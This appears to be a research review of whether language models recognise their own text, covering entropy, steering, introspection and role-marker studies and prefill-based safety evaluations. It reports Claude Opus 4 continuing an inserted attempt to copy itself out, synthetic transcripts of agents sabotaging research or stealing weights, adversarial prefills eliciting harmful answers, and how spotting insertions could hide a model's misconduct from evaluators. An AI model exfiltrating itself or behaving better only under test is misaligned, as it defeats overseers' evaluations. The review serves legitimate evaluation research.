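Suppose two models are just lookup tables. Model A opens its answers with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Well" 10% of the time. After "Sure", it assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two possible next words, which is an entropy of 0.33 nats. After "Well", it assigns them 50% each, which is an entropy of 0.69 nats. Model B is the reverse. It opens with "Well" 90% of the time, and it splits the next word 90/10 after "Well" and 50/50 after "Sure".

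| Reader | Entropy after A's openings | Entropy after B's openings |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0.66 | 0.36 |

Each model is more confident on its own text by 0.29 nats, which is within the range that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured in large models. So the five-by-five comparison rules out the explanation that one model's prose is easy for every model to predict, but not the explanation that training makes a model more confident in its usual role. The results on role markers, size, training stages and characters can't rule that out either, because such training could produce all of them.

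The lookup tables meet this report's definition of implicit recognition, which requires only a difference in predictions. But it matters whether a model also has an internal signal that specifically marks its own text, because training could then attach quite different behaviour to that signal.

Low entropy alone would be a poor signal that a text is the model's own, since Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct didn't claim the famous passages it had memorised. Entropy did track the model's answers in a comparison of 22 characters. For each character's text, G. subtracted the character's own entropy from the assistant's, which removes some of the effect of a text being easy in general. The larger this difference, the less often the assistant claimed the text (correlation −0.81). Confidence and explicit recognition are therefore related in some settings, but the model must also be using something else.

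Asvin G. and Lindsey ran one control that tests for more than a difference in average confidence. If a model's own text merely put it in confident states more often, the activations that distinguish high from low entropy should look much the same on any text. They compared the directions of these activation patterns at equal values of entropy or surprise. They kept the chat model and the conversation format fixed, and changed only whether the assistant's turns were the model's own or came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for the two kinds of text were nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, which the lookup-table explanation doesn't predict.

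I'm not a​ssuming​

 that this settles the matter, because the Qwen model is small, and its turns probably differed from Llama's in quality, style and content as well as in authorship. Another of the paper's results points the same way. When the base and chat versions of Llama read the same web pages, their directions were fairly similar for seven of the eight quantities the researchers examined. So two models reading the same text had similar patterns, and one model reading different texts had different ones. The directions may simply depend on the text. The missing comparison is between two foreign writers. If their directions turned out to be just as unrelated to each other, authorship wouldn't be the cause.

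Another useful test would match texts for predictability. Researchers could pick passages from other sources whose tokens are at least as predictable to the model as those in its own text, then check whether its entropy is still lower on its own text. If predictability fully explains the gap in entropy, the gap should disappear.

The evidence also comes from a narrow set of texts. The 20 questions mostly have textbook answers, so the five models probably answered them similarly, and the gap could be larger or smaller on other tasks. Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that the models they tested were well behind the best available. They also didn't test agents, whose own writing alternates with files, search results and the output of other programs.

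### What this means for the 2023 claim

The base-model results test something different from janus's claim, though they seem to contradict it. In the three-format experiment, the base version of Llama read the chat version's answers, not its own. OLMo-3 is the only base model in the paper that clearly read its own answers in a comparison with foreign ones. Its result is evidence against the idea that base models in general become more confident on their own text, but it is only one model.

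janus was describing occasional remarks, and an average over 20 answers would almost certainly miss those. Suppose that one answer in 200 contained such a remark, and that the model's entropy was 0.5 nats lower throughout that answer. The long-run average would fall by only 0.0025 nats, and a set of 20 answers would have about a 10% chance of including even one case. Answers to simple questions also leave less room for the drift that was supposed to tip the model off. And drift tends to raise a base model's entropy, so a model that was reacting to it might not look more confident at all.

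The test that Goldenberg and Ali agreed on would still be informative. A large base model would write long texts with nobody choosing between continuations, and researchers would count the remarks about being a language model. If 3,000 texts contained none, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000 texts. If remarks did appear, the researchers could give the model human-written texts with the same loops and contradictions. If it made the remarks just as often, that would mean it was reacting to strange text, whoever had written it.

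## What inside a model carries the judgement that it wrote something?

Researchers have recorded and steered models' activations, as in the experiments on surprise, to find what a model relies on when it answers a question about authorship. It could judge by the text's style, compare the text with what it had been about to write, or go by the role marker. There is evidence for each, but it comes from different models and slightly different questions.

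### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a style-based signal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the small chat model that could tell its own texts from people's. They began with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had confidently attributed to the right author. They then asked the model about each text again, giving it two lettered options such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it". It got about 68% of these questions right, and they kept the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts. They subtracted the model's average activations on the human texts in these pairs from its average activations on its own texts. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction from "someone else wrote this" towards "I wrote this".

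Such a vector could also contain irrelevant differences, such as a tendency to answer "A" or to say "I". Ackerman and Panickssery therefore recorded the model's activations as it produced those words in response to simple prompts, and removed from the vector whatever it had in common with those activations.

Adding the vector in layers 14 to 16, about halfway through the model, could make the model say it had written every text, and subtracting the vector could make it say it had written none, whoever the author was. In one example, the model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the vector added it answered "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, so the vector didn't simply make the model agree with everything. Subtracting it strongly did have a modest effect on that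 task, so the negative direction may partly represent "no".

Steering can show that a model responds to a signal, but the model might not normally use that signal, so a better test is to remove it. When Ackerman and Panickssery erased the vector's direction from the activations at layer 16, the probability that the model claimed to have written a text fell from about 50% to under 30%. The same edit had no effect on unrelated tasks or on the base model, which had already failed to recognise its own text.

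They also "coloured" the text by adding the vector to the activations of the text being read, but not to those of the answer. This changed the model's judgement of single texts. It also worked on pairs, where the answer is just "1" or "2" and neither number means "mine". So the vector affects how the model reads a text as well as how it answers. But the model doesn't depend on the vector much when reading. Erasing it from the text made the correct answer less probable in only 53% to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% for a change with no real effect.

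The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or highly technical. In the early layers, the model's own texts activated it more than human texts did, even without a question about authorship. This was also true of the base model. In layers 14 to 16, the vector became related to the answer, but only in the chat model. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that early layers pick up features of the text and middle layers turn them into a decision.

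The link between the two stages is weak, though. Across individual texts, the correlation between how strongly the text activated the vector and the model's answer had an absolute value of 0.11 to 0.14, which accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation. This may be partly because the researchers kept only pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, so the true author and the model's verdict always matched. A vector made from such pairs could mostly represent the verdict and little of the evidence behind it.

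The contrast was also always with human text, so the signal could be one for cheerful, helpful prose. Such a signal would distinguish the model's text from most people's but not from other assistants', and the model showed this pattern once Ackerman and Panickssery had trimmed all texts to the same length.

### A word the model didn't choose

A single word contains too little style to show who wrote it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then put a random word, such as "bread", in the assistant's turn in place of the model's own answer, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that it had been an accident.

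The model could reach that answer by rereading the sentence and working out again what it would have said, or by looking up the prediction it made just before "bread" appeared. To test the second possibility, Lindsey changed the earlier activations without changing the text. Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by taking a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words, then added this vector while the model was reading the part of the sentence before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned "bread" less often, and it sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

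Lindsey repeated this with 50 combinations of sentence and word. Planting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just confused by the interference. Nor did planting the right concept after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so it probably hadn't misread the sentence as containing "bread". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one.

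The planted concept made the model's answer less accurate, because the word was still Lindsey's choice, not the model's. The model seems to check whether a word matches its earlier prediction of what it would say, and it treats a good match as evidence that it produced the word intentionally. It would presumably also claim an inserted word that happened to match its prediction.

Lindsey suggests that the model uses attention to check whether it wrote a word. Attention is the step in which a model, while processing one token, looks up information it stored at earlier ones. Each stored item has a key, which works like a label for its content. Part of this mechanism could compare the word that appeared with keys that reflect the earlier prediction, but Lindsey hasn't located such a circuit. Planting a concept worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. In a separate experiment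 on reporting injected "thoughts", the best layer was about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

### Committing to a topic

Asvin G. and Lindsey extended the idea from single words to whole answers. They wrote eight pairs of prompts. Each pair had an open prompt, such as a request to think of a food, and a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. They first sampled 50 answers to each open prompt from the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-70B. For all eight, the chat model gave its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer topics overall.

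This means the chat model's topic is fairly predictable from the prompt. This doesn't yet show that the model chooses its topic before it starts writing, since it could make the same choice every time when it reaches the word itself.

The next experiment disrupted the choice. As in the example from the first section, the researchers placed the opening of a specific answer, such as "Haggis is", after either its own prompt or the open one. They then measured entropy from token 6 to token 300 of the answer. In every pair, the chat model was less confident when the opening followed the open prompt, where it would probably have chosen something else. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the figure and the abstract agree on this one.)

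The two prompts also ask for slightly different things, which alone could change the entropy. But the base model, given the same prompts and openings, became more confident after the open prompt, perhaps because the opening settled the topic. The chat model's reaction must therefore be due to something about that model, and an existing plan is a reasonable explanation.

### Changing the question after the answer

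Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for an explicit verdict. They told it in the system message that there was a 50% chance researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, analyse its own answer and then state whether the opening was a prefill.

To find out what the verdict depended on, they edited the model's key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that attention looks up. They replaced the entries for the user's question with entries from the other prompt in the pair. They could do this between the model's answer and its analysis, so the answer and all the activations that produced it stayed the same.

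In one version, the model answered the open prompt freely, for example by writing about pizza, and correctly reported no prefill. The researchers then swapped in the cache from the haggis prompt, and the model reported a prefill that didn't exist. They could produce this error in all eight pairs, although the best moment for the swap varied.

In the other version, the model answered the open prompt after a real prefill about haggis. The researchers used the five topics on which it reliably detected short prefills, and it gave probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 that its opening was prefilled. After they swapped in the cache from the matching specific prompt, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

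Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the cache entries as the model's stored intention. But the entries also store the question. If a model has the cache of "Describe haggis" and an answer about pizza, it can detect the mismatch without a stored intention, just as a person reading both could. Lindsey's inserted-word test is less open to this objection, because the model could still copy out the original sentence. A similar check here would plant only the concept of haggis in the cache of the open prompt and confirm that the model could still repeat the prompt correctly.

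The experiment gives clearer evidence about whether the model uses surprise to detect prefills. As the previous section described, the model has an internal record of how unexpected each token was, and this record affects its confidence. To check whether it also affects prefill detection, the researchers calculated how the cache swap changed the output of attention at each layer. They then separated the part of this change that lay within the model's representations of surprise and entropy from the rest. Adding only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while adding only the rest had the full effect of the swap.

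So the information that reversed the verdict didn't pass through the surprise representation. The late swap didn't change the activations on the answer, so any surprise recorded there also stayed the same. Surprise might still contribute to an ordinary verdict, since the experiment tested only what could overturn one. But a model's explicit answers evidently don't always match its confidence. This may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no relation between how predictable a text was to Llama and whether Llama claimed to have written it.

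The model's own explanations are a poor guide to how it reaches its verdicts. In one transcript with a real prefill about a colour, it justified its verdict by saying that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone, after the system message had told it to look for changes in style. But swapping the cache could reverse verdicts without changing a word of the answer.

### Is this introspection?

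The essay *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* accepts that a model in the inserted-word test probably goes back to its earlier processing, but disputes that this amounts to introspection. People online sometimes post nonsense and then explain that a cat walked across the keyboard, so even a base model has to detect odd text and predict an excuse. The vector for "bread" comes from a moment when the model is about to discuss bread, so adding it may lead the model to predict that bread would fit naturally into what comes next. Once "bread" no longer looks odd, the model has no reason to predict an excuse. It would be reusing an earlier prediction to save work, and wouldn't need to recognize the prediction as its own.

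Lindsey's controls don't rule this out, because an expectation about the text would also have to match the inserted word and come before it. A more informative test would put the odd word in someone else's message. If planting "bread" also made the model treat a user's stray "bread" as deliberate, the mechanism would be a general check on whether text makes sense.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection if it tells a system about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. Looking up a stored prediction could qualify by that standard, because an outsider who reads the transcript sees the same out-of-place word whether or not anyone planted a concept, while the model's answer changes with the planted state.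 Lindsey's definition is stricter. The model's report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not just be inferred from the model's output. The model must also represent the state as its own, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for that.

A different worry is that the intervention itself produces the report. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the general problem that changing a model's internal state might change what it says about that state by a route that doesn't involve the state. A commenter applied this to Lindsey's experiment on injected thoughts. If an injected concept makes the model more likely to talk about oceans, it might say "yes, I detect a thought" because that answer leads into the topic.

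Lindsey responded by changing the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept after answering no. Claude Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate of about 20%. This answers the commenter's objection well, but the test used injected thoughts, not inserted words.

The blogger kindgracekind would prefer tests that leave the model's internals alone. One proposal is to add spaces before a text the model has generated and see whether it becomes worse at spotting insertions, since the text would no longer line up with the process of writing it. But the model would reread everything with the spaces in place and form new expectations, which would probably be almost the same as the old ones. If it did no worse at spotting insertions, we would therefore learn little.

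Other experiments support the more basic claim that models can use their earlier states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, even though its activations contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

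Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect that something was wrong without being able to name the planted concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A general ability to detect that something is wrong wouldn't explain the inserted-word result, where the planted concept had to match the word.

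### The same text under three role markers

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model treats text as its own because the conversation attributes it to the assistant. To remove the effects of style and intention, they wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and put each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. Only the role marker and its accompanying formatting differed. The model hadn't generated any of the descriptions, so all of them were foreign text by this report's definition.

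The researchers measured how far apart the three versions were in the model's activations. If D is the distance between two versions, and A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system, the ratio is

R = D(U,S) / average of D(A,U) and D(A,S)

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, R is 0.25, so the assistant version stands apart. The researchers calculated similar ratios for the other two roles. They counted a layer as marked if the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three in at least 80% of the 75 texts reserved for testing. A model had what they call a self-index if any layer after the first third was marked. Of 25 open-weight models, 13 had one.

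The mark also affects what the model predicts. For small differences in the activations, the KL divergence between two predictions grows roughly with the square of the distance. When R is 0.25, changing the role from user to assistant should therefore alter the predictions about 16 times as much as changing it from user to system. Across the 25 models, the measured effect rose with 1/R, but the exponent was about 1.6 instead of 2.

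Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message, offering "you", the user and the system as answers. Seven models recognised the assistant's message as theirs, and all seven had the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the chance of this result would be 0.004. That calculation assumes the models are independent, which overstates the evidence a little, because the seven include two gpt-oss models and three that are versions of Qwen or related to it. Some of the seven also recognised the message only in a loose sense. A model qualified if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the assistant's message than for the others, even if it usually gave the wrong answer.

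Six models had the mark but didn't recognise the message, so the mark alone isn't enough for recognition. In the main test, where the message opened the conversation, Gemma-4-31B neither had the mark nor recognised the message. When the message instead followed a user's request for a short description, the model had the mark and recognised the message.

### Removing and installing the mark

To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues found the eight directions in each layer along which the assistant and user versions of the same text differed most. They then edited messages along those directions only. Removal gives an assistant message the values that the same text has as a user message, and installation does the reverse to a user message. The table shows how often each model answered "you", with the rates after editing calculated from the reported changes.

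| Model | Assistant message | After removal | User message | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
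| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Removal worked in every model, while installation had almost no effect on GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions changed the rates by at most 0.15. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers, so the edits had not caused general damage.

These results might apply only to one particular question, so the researchers also had the models play a number-guessing game with no question about authorship. The setter picks a secret number, and the other player guesses it. One player writes a message saying they are the setter, and the model responds next. If the message is in the assistant's turn, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is in the user's turn, the model should guess a number.

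MiMo and EXAONE usually acted as the setter whether or not that was their role, so the researchers left them out. The other models nearly always chose the right role before any editing. Removal cut the share of games in which gpt-oss-120b acted as the setter from 100% to zero. The share for gpt-oss-20b fell by 53 percentage points under one set of instructions and 36 under another. But Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning kept the right role in every game after removal, even though the same edit had stopped it from claiming messages. Installation, though, changed its role in 5% of games under one set of instructions and 25% under the other.

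The edits never shifted a model's role the wrong way, but they suggest that some models also track whose turn it is by means outside the eight directions.

The marker the model uses may also include more than the word "assistant". Qwen's chat format puts an empty reasoning block before earlier assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left that block out, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning answered "you" for 10% of assistant messages, down from 79%. The two gpt-oss models depended much less on such formatting.

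The mark seems to come from training, because two older Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lacked it. The researchers guess that the specific cause is reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where a model has to distinguish its own actions from the results tools return. They haven't compared the same model before and after such training.

### When the cues disagree

The role-marker study can't show whether a model can recognize its own style, because the text never changed. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments always asked about text quoted within a prompt, where the marker couldn't reveal who had written it, so they don't test the marker's effect. Neither study shows which cue a model would follow if the style and the marker indicated different authors.

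The prefill experiments give a partial answer. "Bread" and "Haggis is" both appeared in the assistant's turn, so the role marker attributed them to the model, but the model could still deny writing them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports that when a text's style conflicts with its role marker, a model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style more than the marker. The marker may therefore be a default that the model drops when the content doesn't fit.

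But the questions also differed. Li and colleagues asked who wrote a message, while Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say a word. A model could answer, without contradicting itself, that it said "bread" and that it did so by accident. It could also take the first question to be about the layout of the conversation and the second about its own expectations.

No one has run all of these tests on a single model, so some of the differences in results could come from differences between models rather than between mechanisms. An experiment on one model could settle much of this by independently varying three things: whether a message is in the model's style, whether it fits what the model was about to output, and whether it is in the assistant's turn. If the model relied only on the turn marker, it would identify all four of the eight kinds of message in the assistant's turn as its own,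 however odd they were. If it relied on style, it would also identify messages in the user's turn as its own when they matched its style. Asking the model whether it wrote each message and whether it meant it would show whether the two answers depend on the same cue.

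## Do models notice when their earlier words were written by someone else?

Some behaviour is too rare for evaluators to wait for, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. To see what the model would do after starting, they can write the beginning of the attempt into the assistant's turns and let the model continue. Anthropic ran a test of this kind for its 2025 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) on Claude Opus 4. Wang and colleagues recount that once Opus 4 believed it had begun such an attempt, it would generally continue. Anthropic described this as the model deferring too much to a user, who in these cases was a past instance of the model.

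The test works only if the model mistakes the inserted turns for its own. If it can tell that someone else wrote them, evaluators learn only how it behaves after someone else's misconduct, and it might behave worse after its own.

### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

Wang and colleagues call the ability to tell inserted turns from real ones prefill awareness. They measured it with harmless questions, because a model that rejects an inserted plan to seize power may be refusing to do harm rather than noticing that the plan was inserted. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 either-or questions about everyday matters, such as mountains or beaches, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked eight models every question in seven wordings and kept the questions each model answered the same way every time, which left between 346 and 673 per model.

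The insertions were the three kinds from the first section: false reasoning, a false opening of 15 to 30 words, and a whole false earlier reply. In the main test, the model being tested had written the insertions itself, but they are still foreign text because it wrote them in another context and under instructions to argue for a particular option.

A model detects an insertion if, when asked afterwards, it answers that some of its earlier words were not its own. It resists an insertion if it moves away from the inserted position, whether or not it notices anything. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the openings and 9% of the earlier replies that opposed its preferences. It never flagged an untouched conversation.

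Wang and colleagues summarise these results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions caught and the share of untouched conversations correctly judged genuine. Guessing scores 50%. A model that catches 35% of insertions with no false alarms scores 67.5%, so Opus scored between 55% and 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more, 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the inserted openings, with false-alarm rates of up to 4%. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) caught almost nothing.

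Across all combinations of model, type of insertion and direction of argument, detection and resistance had a correlation of 0.08. That correlation is between averages, so the two could still be correlated within a single model. For inserted reasoning, the published breakdown implies that Opus returned to its own preference in about 68% of the trials where it detected the insertion and 38% of those where it didn't.

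Noticing the tampering may not have caused the reversal. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had given its answer, so a model that had just contradicted its earlier words had a new reason to suspect them. Half of Opus's explanations for disowning an earlier reply mentioned such a contradiction.

### What gives an insertion away

To separate style from content, the researchers had other models reword the insertions while keeping the same arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Opus 4.5, 6 for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model originally detected 20% of insertions, multiplying the odds by 5 would raise that to about 56%. Rewording had no such effect on Gemini 3 Flash.

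The rewording had almost no effect on resistance, which depended on what the insertion argued for. The odds that a model would abandon the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times higher when that position opposed its preference. This is expected, since a model has little reason to abandon a position it already prefers. A more informative result is that Opus was easier to sway on questions it had answered less consistently, but no better or worse at detecting the insertion on them.

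Detection nearly disappeared when the insertions sounded more natural. The researchers showed each model five of its own ordinary answers to imitate while it wrote the insertions. Opus then detected 6% of the inserted reasoning and none of the openings or earlier replies, and Sonnet's detection of reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. These insertions still argued against the models' preferences, so in this test the models had mostly been reacting to a slightly unnatural style. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, some models can check a word against their earlier intentions, but a wrong choice between tea and coffee may be too small a mismatch to trigger that check.

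A model that misses ordinary insertions may still notice those in a very unusual style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions written in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 96% of those written in a cutesy internet dialect full of "uwu". DeepSeek V3 flagged only 7.5% of the "uwu" insertions.

Detection also depends on how the model is asked. In the standard setup, Opus was told that someone might have tampered with the text and had to answer immediately. Without that explanation, it did worse on every type of insertion. When it could reason first, it detected 95% of the inserted reasoning that opposed its preferences. On false earlier replies, its balanced accuracy rose from near chance to around 70% when it could reason or had a list of warning signs.

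Opus might do much worse than 95% on text inserted into its real hidden reasoning. The researchers couldn't write there, so they put the text in the visible answer, after a marker that opens a block of reasoning. The marker may have helped Opus detect the inserted text, since Opus rarely produces it for casual questions and cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for these cases. But the paper's examples of untouched answers contain the same marker, so it can't be the whole explanation if the other untouched answers were like them.

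Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in their 2025 post *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer). Their conclusion agrees with the near-zero detection rates in half of the models Wang and colleagues tested. The high detection rates come from Claude models, in tests where the inserted text was conspicuous or the question made it much easier to detect.

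Models can also recover from altered reasoning without recognizing that someone altered it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, and found that the models were generally robust. *Process or Result?* (2025), however, found that altered text at the end of the reasoning could lead models to ignore the correct steps before it. When a problem has a right answer, a model can check whether the text is correct, so it can fix an error without identifying who made it.

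### When the inserted words are harmful

Evaluators are usually more interested in inserted misconduct than in inserted opinions on everyday topics, so Wang and colleagues repeated their test on 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. Opus moved away from the inserted reasoning 87% of the time, compared with 49% on the everyday questions. But its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing.

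Essentially none of the answers that resisted the inserted text disowned it. In one case, the inserted reply was that waking a niece for school is immoral. Opus reversed the verdict but treated the reply as its own mistake, describing its first response as "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted the opening words of the models' responses to get them to answer harmful requests, then asked each model whether it had intended the response. When the insertion had changed a model's behaviour, the models answered that the response was intended 25.3% of the time on average.

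They also calculated a recognition gap:

gap = share of untouched responses claimed − share of inserted responses claimed

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 percentage points. It claimed as its own about 87% of its untouched responses and 13% of those with an inserted opening. The gap was small or negative for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

But a model could show a large gap without knowing who wrote each response. In these cases, the untouched response was typically a refusal and the other was harmful, so a model could produce the gap by standing by refusals and disapproving of harm. In their explanations, the models mostly mentioned safety or their duty to refuse. When Nguyen and colleagues edited the models to remove an activation direction associated with refusing, the gap nearly vanished. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that no longer refuses might have given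 the harmful answer anyway. Removing a random direction also reduced the gap in most cases, so refusal isn't the only factor.

The models' answers also depended on which question they were asked. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the Qwen models with at least 8 billion parameters almost always said no, whether or not text had been inserted. Qwen3-14B's gap of 74 points therefore fell to zero. Training could improve the models' answers about what they had meant, but this didn't carry over to the question about tampering. In most of the models, the training also made the inserted openings more likely to lead to harmful answers.

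### Longer and more realistic transcripts

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research or stealing model weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and another model checked that they looked realistic. The researchers cut each transcript off near the end, presented it to the tested model as its own history, and had the model continue it. When they then asked about the earlier messages, Claude Opus 4.5 answered that it had not written them in 88% of cases.

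This setting matters most for safety tests, but the 88% is hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable examples of actual misconduct by Opus 4.5. A model that always answered "not me" would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly did this on coding tasks, where it denied writing most of its own successful work as well as other models'. Opus 4.5 could also have denied writing the transcripts because it wouldn't expect to behave that way.

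To get proper controls, the researchers collected harmless transcripts from six models and asked each model about its own transcripts and the others'. The coding transcripts came from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. The chats and agent tasks came from Petri, a tool in which another model plays the user. The table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across four wordings of the question.

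| Model | Coding | Chat | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52–80% | 51–55% | 50–73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53–86% | 49–59% | 46–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67–81% | 42–55% | 49–67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41–58% | 54–74% | 50–78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–57% | 50–51% | 47–53% |

The Claude models could often recognise their own coding work but not their own chats, while GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding. A general ability to recognise one's own writing shouldn't reverse like this between settings, or vanish when the question is reworded. The models were probably relying on incidental cues in each set of transcripts.

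One such cue was success. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding transcript if the bug had been fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed it with the words "I remember the whole thinking process." (Models also judge actions more leniently when these appear to be their own, a bias that the next section covers.)

The researchers' testing software, Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, accidentally introduced another cue. When it reloaded GPT-5.2's transcripts, it could add a hidden tag containing a coded message identifier to the end of the assistant's messages. People reading the transcripts in Inspect couldn't see the tags, but the tested model could, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Leaving the tags in changed Opus 4.5's rate of authorship answers by 24 percentage points on chats. The rate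 moved about 9 points in the opposite direction on coding transcripts, a difference of only four answers out of 47.

### Spotting the odd turn out

Results from these tests are hard to compare because the models read transcripts of different lengths, formats and quality. Wang and colleagues therefore gave 14 models the same 2,772 items, built from 198 conversations in two public collections. Some items kept every original turn, while in the rest the researchers had replaced one assistant turn, usually with text from one of six models. Each tested model rated how likely it was that a given turn came from a different source than the rest.

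Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. But none of the original turns came from the tested model, so this tests whether models can spot inconsistency, not whether they recognize their own text.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they rated the replaced turns as less suspicious than the originals. One printed example suggests why. The original assistant wrote short, casual replies about crime near an address, and the replacement was a neat list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the change of style and gave the turn an 85% chance of being an insertion. GPT-4o-mini gave it 10%, perhaps because it associates neat lists with assistants.

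Models hardly ever mentioned an insertion unless someone asked. The researchers had 14 models write 38,808 continuations of the conversations. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its continuations. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced a reply with a passage about a programming tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 was 100% sure the passage had been inserted, but when told to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage.

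In March 2026, *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, members of the same group, described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous. The June paper calls it "substantial". Both descriptions fit the results. Some models detect far more insertions than expected by chance, with few false alarms, but they rely on cues that evaluators can often remove.

### What this does to a test

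Suppose that a model would continue its own misconduct 30% of the time, but would continue misconduct it recognised as someone else's only 2% of the time. If it saw through 88% of the inserted transcripts, the test would find a rate of

0.88 × 2% + 0.12 × 30% ≈ 5%

and the evaluators would underestimate the danger by a factor of nearly six. These are invented rates, apart from the 88%, but Wang and colleagues' real results are open to the same doubt. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of transcripts and Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, in about 58%. The newer model may be better behaved. It may also be better at recognising inserted text, or at recognising a test.

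The error is large only if recognising the insertion changes what the model does. Some evidence from the everyday questions suggests it doesn't, since rewording the insertions made the Claude models much more likely to detect them but barely affected resistance. A system message warning Opus about insertions raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but the message also told Opus not to let such text steer it, so Opus may just have been following that instruction.

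Neither result shows what would happen with serious misconduct, where a model might have a reason to behave differently. Evaluators could test this by showing a model the same misconduct written in its own style and in another style. If the model were more willing to continue when the text sounded like its own, the usual test would make it seem better behaved than it is.

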